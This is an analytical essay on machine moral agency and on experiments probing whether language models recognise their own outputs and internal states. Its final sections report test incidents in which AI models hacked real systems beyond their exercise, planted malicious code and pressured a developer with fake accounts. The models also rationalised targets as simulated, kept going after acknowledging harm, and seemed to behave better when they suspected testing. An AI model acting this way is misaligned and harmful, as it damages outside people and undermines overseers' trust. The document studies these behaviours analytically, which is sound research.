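The requirement about evidence and understanding is an information-processing condition. A car maker could meet it by having mechanics report faults to a safety committee that can order a recall. If the reports never leave the repair shops, the company may go on selling cars with bad brakes without the directors knowing. Their ignorance would not normally excuse the company, because it could have set up a better way of reporting faults.

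Pettit gives an example in which a group reaches a judgment that none of its members shares. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electric shocks. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Bearable loss? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
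| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the three questions separately and follow the results, they will buy the device even though each of them thinks they shouldn't. The group judges that the device is worth buying, but no member consciously makes that judgment.

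Semler mentions the obvious objection that a company's members are conscious even if the company isn't, so they may supply the experience that moral agency needs. All three employees presumably know what pain is like, which may be why they take electric shocks seriously. Semler does not rely on corporations, partly because of this objection.

Suppose the company replaced its employees with software one at a time, and its reports and decisions stayed just as good. If moral agency requires experience, the company would stop being a moral agent at some point, perhaps when the last person left, even though it still took account of the same facts in the same way. Véliz could accept this result, strange as it sounds, and say that the company had been a moral agent only because of its people. So corporations support the view that a moral agent needs no experience of its own, but not the view that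 one could exist if nobody experienced anything.

### Newer arguments for and against

Other recent work on responsibility partly supports Semler's view. King and Peter Carruthers also conclude that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out future machines that are limited moral agents without being conscious. They think such machines would not be moral patients (beings that matter for their own sake) and so would challenge the traditional view that every moral agent is also a moral patient. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

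Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Semler in support of a similar claim about what John Rawls called a sense of justice, the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act from them rather than merely in accordance with them. To the objection that this last difference would be hard to detect in a being that felt nothing, they reply that Rawls wanted to distinguish committed citizens from those who obey only while it suits them, and that the two groups differ in what they would do if their circumstances changed. Engineers could test a machine for this by checking whether it supported fair rules both when it was in a majority and when it was later in a minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that the machine might recognise the test and behave differently, and they don't think any existing system has a sense of justice.

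Reliable behaviour is not enough, however. They mention that a machine could be made reliable by adding a monitor that blocks any unjust action the machine proposes. A crook whose lawyer vetoed all his illegal schemes would reliably obey the law, but not out of respect for it. Their more promising suggestion is to look inside the system and find out whether the principles of justice are producing its decisions. This would show whether the machine was using moral information, though not whether using it felt like anything.

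In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) holds that a responsible agent must recognise its actions as its own and have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. These conditions might exclude Semler's robot. A thermometer's reading, for example, means something only to the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet allows that physical processes might produce such meaning. If a thought means something to an agent when the agent can reason with it and correct it, Semler's robot could meet the second condition. If the thought must also feel like something, Keshet would need to explain why, as Semler asks of anyone who requires consciousness.

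Even if the robot were a moral agent, people might have good reasons not to let it make certain decisions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that a machine without experience would differ from people in its moral status and its emotions, and that some decisions should therefore stay with human beings. A defendant could accept that a robot judge was a moral agent and still object to it, for example because he thinks that a judge who could not suffer in prison should not send people there.

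## Whether language models know what they have done

Semler could stipulate that her imaginary robot knew what it was doing, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, know what they are doing. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. When someone chats with the model, it processes the whole conversation so far, produces one token, adds it to the conversation and repeats the process.

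Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from a woman called Amira because of her postcode. The model might know that it rejected her, that it tends to reject people from her district, or that her postcode made the difference in her case. It could know any of these without knowing the others. The manager who misread her own motives at least knew what she had done. A model that couldn't register that it had rejected Amira would be more like Kenneth Parks, who killed his mother-in-law while sleepwalking.

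### What it did

The letter to Amira normally stays in the transcript, so the model can process it again, much as people can reread their sent emails. But to know what it has done, the model also has to register that it wrote the letter, just as Marta had to realise that her neighbour meant her. Chat software labels each message as coming from the assistant (the model), the user or the system (usually the developer's instructions). A model could process these labels without treating the assistant's messages as its own.

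Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 models the same text as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In 13 models, an internal mark distinguished the assistant message from the other two. Seven of the 13 also recognised the message as their own when asked who had written it. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, claimed messages labelled as its own with a probability of 0.77, and other messages with a probability of at most 0.07. None of the 12 models without the internal mark recognised its own messages.

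Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. When they removed it from a model's own message, the model almost always stopped claiming to have written that message. When they added it to a user's message, the model became more likely to claim to have written that message, though sometimes only slightly. The models could still do multiplication and repeat the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't just impaired the models generally.

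In another test, the model read a message saying that its writer had chosen a secret number. Nobody asked the model who the writer was, but it had to invite a guess if it had written the message and make a guess if the user had. Among models that could play this game, editing the mark shifted which role they took. So information about authorship can guide what a model does next, as well as what it reports. Ismael and Pollock used their robot's symbol for itself to guide action in the same way, whereas Marta's belief about "Marta" didn't guide what she did.

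The information isn't very reliable, however. The mark depends on the label, and the models claimed to have written texts that the researchers had supplied, as long as those texts had the right label.

People can put words into the assistant's side of a transcript, which is called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice. They wrote 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. Then they inserted text in which the model seemed to argue for the opposite answer. When they asked afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its text, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on where the text was, and never reported an insertion when there was none. With the most helpful prompting, it noticed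 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning.

The model often went back to its usual preference without reporting anything odd. It did this in 28 per cent of cases when the researchers had made up an entire earlier answer. This would return it to indie games but wouldn't reveal that the earlier answer was fake.

Wang and colleagues also ran tests on longer records, including attempts to fix software. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding work and close to chance on chat logs, while the reverse was true of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding attempts as their own when the attempts had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost everything, including most of its own successes. People also like to take credit for what went well, but they can usually remember whether they did the work, whereas the models had to judge from style, formatting and other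 clues. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes a model's recognition of its own text as attributing authorship without any memory of writing.

When the researchers just asked models to continue a conversation containing a replaced turn, the models almost never remarked on it, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Being able to answer questions about one's past conduct is less useful if nobody asks them. The models are a little like the psychopaths who reacted to a threat when an experimenter told them to watch for it.

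Besides the text, models have one other source of information, the intermediate results they store while processing a question and can use later. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, forced its answer to begin "Haggis is", and then had it report whether someone else had written the opening. It reported that someone had. When they replaced its stored results for the question with those for "Describe haggis", it no longer reported this. The answer was the same in both cases, so the model must have been comparing it with stored information about what it had been going to say. The replacement also worked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form and a technology, though less completely for the element. This faintly resembles the knowledge without observation that Anscombe thought people have of their intentional acts.

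On this evidence, some models know what they have done in the sense that matters for excuses, provided the transcript is intact and still available to them. The model that wrote to Amira has her application and its own reply, and could work out from them that she won't get the money. Other models apparently lack the mark that identifies which messages were theirs.

### What it tends to do

In *Tell Me about Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on a narrow task. Some learned to prefer risky lotteries to safe ones, and when later asked about their attitude to risk, they described it as risk-seeking. Others learned to write computer code with security holes, and they reported that their code was insecure. The training did not include these descriptions, and the models gave them without first choosing a lottery or writing any code to base them on.

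These self-descriptions can change when a model's behaviour changes. Training a model on narrowly bad material, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings moved back when further training improved their behaviour. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models trained on bad code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also found that whether a model's self-description matched its behaviour depended on what it had been fine-tuned on. A bank could reasonably ask its model whether it discriminates against certain districts, but it should check the answer against the model's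 decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether models get information about their own actions in a way that outsiders can't. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face, your behaviour or what you tell them. Felix Binder and colleagues provided the first notable evidence that models have something similar in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted it better than other models trained to do the same.

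In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models for privileged access, without giving them any special training. Using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce and also asked it which was better. The models did well on both measures, but the two often disagreed. If a model had privileged access to its own tendencies, its answers should match them better than they match another model's. But a model's answers matched its own tendencies no better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from different random starting values.

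It is as if a man were asked whether he says "who" or "whom" and answered from what he had learned at school. His answer might be right, but it would be just as good a guide to how his brother talks.

These findings are compatible, because Binder's team trained its models to predict themselves and Song's team did not. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report their internal signals, and leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access.

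This dispute matters less for moral agency than whether the agent can take information about its conduct into account the next time it acts. A man with a bad temper may learn about it from his neighbours, and a model could learn from an audit that it turns down people from Amira's district. The man can remember what his neighbours told him, but the model will have lost the auditor's report when the next conversation starts, unless somebody has saved it or used it to retrain the model.

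### How it arrived at an answer

Models are much worse at explaining how they reached their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked it how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

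Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases. The bank's model might similarly write a page about Amira's income and never mention her postcode, even if the postcode affected its decision.

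Models also cannot reliably report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of words is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

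Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly selected weights for different considerations. The models could then report those weights quite accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This is the right kind of knowledge, since it concerns why the model chooses as it does. But the models may have been reporting something they learned about themselves in training, without observing any particular decision as they made it.

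Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether models can detect what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2025, he describes a method called concept injection. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for a request about bread and subtracted the average for requests about other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it was doing something else:

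$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_{\text{bread}} - a_{\text{average}})$$

Here $h$ stands for the model's normal activations at one layer, $h'$ for the altered activations, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

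Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models whose inner workings are open to inspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 into a smaller one, Gemma3-27B. The table gives the best results for the first three models, and Gemma's results before and after the researchers disabled its tendency to refuse requests.

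| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusals disabled | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The change in Gemma suggests that post-training had taught it to deny having thoughts, and that this hid much of what it could detect. A model's denial that anything is going on inside it is therefore weak evidence that nothing is. Developers have released much more capable models since these experiments, so the hit rates are not an upper limit on what language models can detect.

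The models were far better at noticing an injection than at identifying it. When Qwen noticed one but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Any later success in naming the concept could come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about that concept. Some reports were also plainly false. At one setting where Qwen was good at detecting injections, it reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

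Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were reacting to anything odd, whether in their activations or in the prompt. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if it works by detecting anomalies.

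Both sides are partly right, and they disagree partly about what "introspection" means. A driver who notices a strange noise from the engine has learned something about the car, even if she would react the same way to a noise from the road, but she doesn't yet know what is wrong. Similarly, a model that detected only that something was unusual while it was handling Amira's application would not know that it was a bias against her district.

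### How well people know their own choices

The models' failures should be compared with how people do. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

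People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including suspicions they mentioned later raised the figure to only 26 per cent. Many of those who noticed nothing gave reasons for their choice that could not have been the real ones, such as liking the earrings of a woman they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to people who had missed every swap, 84 per cent thought they would have noticed.

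It also affects moral opinions. In 2012, Hall and colleagues asked 160 people how much they agreed with a set of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

Lindsey ran a very similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.1. He forced it to answer "bread" when the word had nothing to do with the conversation, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally answered that this was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, it often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. Claude was therefore checking its answer against a record of its intentions, which the earlier injection had changed. Johansson's participants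 had an accurate record, if they remembered the face at all, but mostly failed to check it.

These results do not show that language models know their own choices as well as people do. Opus 4.5's detection rates of 9 to 35 per cent look similar to the human ones, but the researchers asked it directly whether someone had inserted text, while nobody warned Johansson's participants about a swap. The participants also chose between strangers' faces, and the choice had no consequences. People would be better at noticing a swap involving someone they know well, such as their own child.

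Still, the experiments rule out some standards for moral agency. If a moral agent had to explain its choices correctly, or always notice when somebody had replaced them, most of Johansson's participants would fail. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to people, who, in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account, sense that something is unusual in their own thinking and then invent an explanation. A model that wrongly explains how it adds does no worse in this respect. Neither explaining a choice wrongly nor missing a replacement disqualifies an agent that can still register what it is doing and whom this affects.

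### Whether any of this is introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan propose a deliberately undemanding definition: a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state causes the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this is too easy to satisfy. A man who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever can report it correctly, but he hasn't found it out by introspection. They require a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

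In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova gives three arguments that language models do not introspect at all. The first is that introspection takes time and needs one subject who lasts throughout, and a language model has no such subject. The second relies on the idea that people can't be wrong about *whose* mental state they are introspecting. If I feel a pain, I may misjudge its cause, but I can't discover that it was my neighbour's. Zakharova argues that models can make this mistake because their reports about themselves are based on text that could equally support judgments about another system. The third is that if monitoring one's own states were enough for introspection, far too many things would introspect, including a phone that reports its battery level and switches to a power-saving mode.

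The experiments partly support the second argument. When Li and colleagues added the internal mark to a user's message, models misidentified the message as their own. But Lindsey's model reported the injected thought before producing any text about it, so not every report a model makes about itself is based on text.

Moral agency doesn't require immunity to this kind of error. Perry made such an error in the supermarket and could still correct it. The third argument is a persuasive objection to calling all self-monitoring introspection, but it doesn't settle whether self-monitoring is enough to tell an agent what it is doing. A phone lacks moral agency for other reasons. For example, it doesn't understand that someone needs it to call an ambulance.

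Cappelen and Dever, who deny that first-person thought is special, argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from what these systems plainly do, like answering questions and making suggestions. They reason that anything that answers questions has knowledge, and that anything with knowledge has beliefs. They reject the objection that the system is "just" predicting tokens, because a low-level description of how something works does not settle whether it has a mind. By the same reasoning, a model that answers questions about itself would have knowledge of itself.

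They seem right about low-level descriptions, since one could also describe a human brain as just cells exchanging signals. But a model can answer a question about itself without knowing the answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered incorrectly. One has to check which questions about itself a model answers correctly, and whether it would have answered differently if the facts had been different. Models pass this check most often when asked what they did.

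### Model, instance or character

Even if language models know what they have done, it is unclear what "they" refers to. It could be the model, meaning the trained network, which may handle thousands of conversations at once. It could be an instance, meaning a single run of the network that handles Amira's application and then ends. Or it could be the character, the polite loan officer who signs the letter.

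Shanahan compares a language model to an actor. The character may have beliefs and regrets, but Shanahan denies that the network needs any of its own to play the part. Zakharova adds that a fictional character's diary can be full of introspection without anyone introspecting. The diary does at least have an author. She cites Jonathan Birch's point that different data centres may process successive steps of one conversation, so no single machine handles all of it. Birch thinks users are under the illusion of talking to one lasting individual.

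The point about data centres is weaker than it looks, because the transcript links the steps of a conversation. Similarly, a patient may see a different nurse on every shift and still get consistent treatment because each nurse reads the notes. But the transcript can't link Amira's conversation to the next applicant's.

There is also evidence that post-training ties a model more closely to the assistant persona than an actor is tied to a role. G. and Lindsey had five models process answers written by themselves and by each other. Each model was most certain of what would come next when it had written the text itself. In Llama-3.1-70B, this difference appeared only after post-training. The difference persisted when the researchers told all the models to talk like pirates, but Llama was most certain when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

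*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar result with injected concepts. Gemma detected them best in the assistant role, and it reported injections that hadn't happened when the prompt turned the conversation into a story about named characters. This suggests that any self-monitoring belongs to the network in its role as the assistant, so the actor and the role may be harder to separate than Shanahan's comparison implies. The result doesn't show that the assistant is a real agent.

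Keshet thinks none of these candidates could be responsible, because a responsible agent must recognise its actions as its own and answer for them. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, since randomness does not make an answer anyone's own.

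That is correct, but randomness doesn't prevent an act from being one's own either. A man who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends to betray has still betrayed one of them. Keshet also claims that a model's computations involve no self-reference or ownership. Li and colleagues' results count against the claim about self-reference, at least for the seven models that recognised their own messages and used the same internal mark to do so. Ownership is harder to test. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues chose as an example, someone had inserted a message in which the assistant boasted of committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that it wouldn't say such a thing. Keshet could answer that the model was only imitating a person who disowns a remark. The disagreement would then be about whether a model's words can mean anything to it, which tests of what it recognises won't settle.

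The instance is the best candidate for knowing what it did, because it has the transcript. But the tendency to turn down people from Amira's district belongs to the network, which existed before her application arrived and will still exist afterwards. A person has both the knowledge and the tendency, so someone who learns that she has treated an applicant unfairly can remember this, look for a pattern in her earlier decisions, and be more careful in later ones. If Amira complains next week, the bank's software will probably start a new instance. That instance can read the letter if the bank supplies it, but so could a model from a different company.

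This affects blame as well as knowledge, and it matters in practice now that Claude models have attacked real systems during tests. Unlike John, who threw away the instructions for his button, an instance that starts with Amira's application has had no earlier chance to learn about the network's bias. If it doesn't know about the bias, and nothing in front of it could have revealed it, it has a good excuse, and so will the next instance. The bank could remove this excuse by keeping a record of decisions and complaints that every instance had to consult. An instance that ignored the record would then be open to blame, though partly for a pattern that other instances had created.

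## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that lasted 10 to 34 hours, and some of them saw repeated signs that the systems belonged to strangers. An instance that works on one task for a day has many chances to find out what it is doing, whereas the instance that rejected Amira had no earlier chance to find out about its bias.

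Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes four such incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let it reach the real internet. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits.

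In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site where programmers download code. Fifteen outside computers installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that check new software, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into the firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the test's made-up company, copied its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. A fault in the test prevented it from doing so, and the model went on to break into somebody else's machine.

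### What the models took themselves to be doing

All these models had the information that they were breaking into computers, because that was their task. The moral question is whether they also had the information that the owners had not agreed to it.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real. When Anthropic's researchers stopped copies of the run at various points and asked about this, the copies said the company was real 89 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent of the time they also said that they had permission, mostly because they assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had given this permission, the copies always conceded that they didn't have it.

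The researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model touched the real system in about 69 per cent of replays without a notice forbidding access, in 23 per cent with such a notice on the company's system, and in none with an instruction from the operator. So Opus 4.7 could use information about permission when it had it. It was wrong about a fact and could have corrected the mistake by asking itself one question, but it asked it in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

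Mythos 5 is a harder case. It repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, and in July Anthropic accepted this. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72 per cent of its actions, and had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet after only 1 per cent.

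This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 had good reason to believe it was in one, but what happened during the test should have made it reconsider. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is not a normal part of such an exercise, and it treated the security firms' scanners as scripted characters. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

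The research model tested at great length whether the system was real, but it favoured the answer that let it continue. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66 per cent.

### Recklessness and culpable ignorance

A mistake about the facts excuses someone only if they are not to blame for making it. Under the American Model Penal Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware. A driver is reckless if he sees children near the road and speeds past them anyway, and negligent if he speeds past a school because he has forgotten that term has started.

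Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely, for a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. This usage doesn't specify whether the model was aware of the risk. By the code's standard, Opus 4.7 looks negligent, because the possibility that it had no permission hardly ever came up.

Mythos 5 looks reckless, at least early on. Soon after settling on its plan, it wrote that uploading the software to the real site would be an attack on the real world and not okay, then said it was fairly confident that the site was simulated. When the researchers questioned copies of the model from around this point, up to 88 per cent acknowledged that their actions might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15 per cent over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the software, more than a thousand actions later.

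If Mythos 5 really did believe by then that nothing around it was real, it would resemble the shipowner in W. K. Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself into trusting it. The ship sinks with emigrants aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford accepts that the man's belief was sincere but still finds him guilty, because he formed it by stifling his doubts. This is culpable ignorance, as it was when John threw away the instruction booklet for his button. Mythos 5 had doubts earlier in the same run, so it could be blamed for its later actions because of how it handled those doubts.

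There is also some evidence that its belief was not entirely sincere. Copies acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When a copy admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases, and stopped or did less in 7 per cent. Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 places where Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, the tools produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

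In a person, this would be enough for blame. For Mythos 5, it also matters whether its doubts could have changed what it did.

### Replays of an attack on a developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise, this time deliberately with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that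 in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). On long tasks, a model runs out of room for text, so it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the developer. They then added as many as 16 statements suggesting or saying that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.

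The researchers started copies of the model from each edited summary and either let them continue the task, with a simulator supplying the internet's responses, or asked them about the developer. They replayed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays.

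One set of Mythos 5 copies answered a question about whether an attack would be harmful, and another set carried out the attack. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* is therefore not quite accurate in reporting that the model agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could work out from the summary that the attack would hurt somebody, but not that the attacking copies had done so. In many replays the question apparently never came up, as only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

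On Neil Levy's account, this may even count in the model's favour, since the facts about the developer were not guiding its behaviour. But Alessandra, who forgot her dog in the van, would have run back as soon as she was reminded. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the earlier incident and reminded copies of Mythos 5, few of them stopped. The research model behaved similarly. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it wouldn't proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

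Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers use such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of it, which assumes what it is supposed to prove. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were just careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the developer was real, so the researchers seem right to call this motivated reasoning.

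### Newer models

Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack on the developer when given summaries that led them to say, if asked, that it would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

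The institute also tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises. Anthropic ran a separate simulation in which the only way to succeed was to go beyond the exercise.

| Model | Institute: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: did something severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
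| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of act, such as faking an identity, and because the AI model running its simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8's 8 per cent may be too low because it often ran out of room before the institute's exercises ended. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the developer in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

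XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 considered that its behaviour might be under test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. If that is why they held back, they are like the psychopath who behaves well in front of a camera, and nobody yet knows what they would do if they didn't suspect a test.

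When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, it was mostly because they reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 didn't finish an attack, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account.

### Why knowing about the harm did not stop Mythos 5

Mythos 5 has some capacity to recognise that it is about to harm a stranger. Fresh copies judged most of the evidence correctly, and copies that read the edited summary usually saw the harm. In one of Anthropic's replays, a single line stating flatly that a site was live on the public internet stopped every copy from uploading the software by its original route, although 22 per cent looked for a simulated way to do it. Mythos 5 may lack the ability to recognise harm reliably in the middle of a long and difficult task, which would be a much narrower impediment than lacking the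 capacity altogether.

Another possibility is that the model has the capacity and doesn't use it, like the psychopaths who overlooked a threat because they were busy with something else. This fits the runs in which harm never came up, but not all of Anthropic's replays. In one, the researchers added signs that the site was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the software. The share of copies writing that the site might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share going beyond the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. One copy wrote that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Some of these copies must have noticed the danger and gone ahead.

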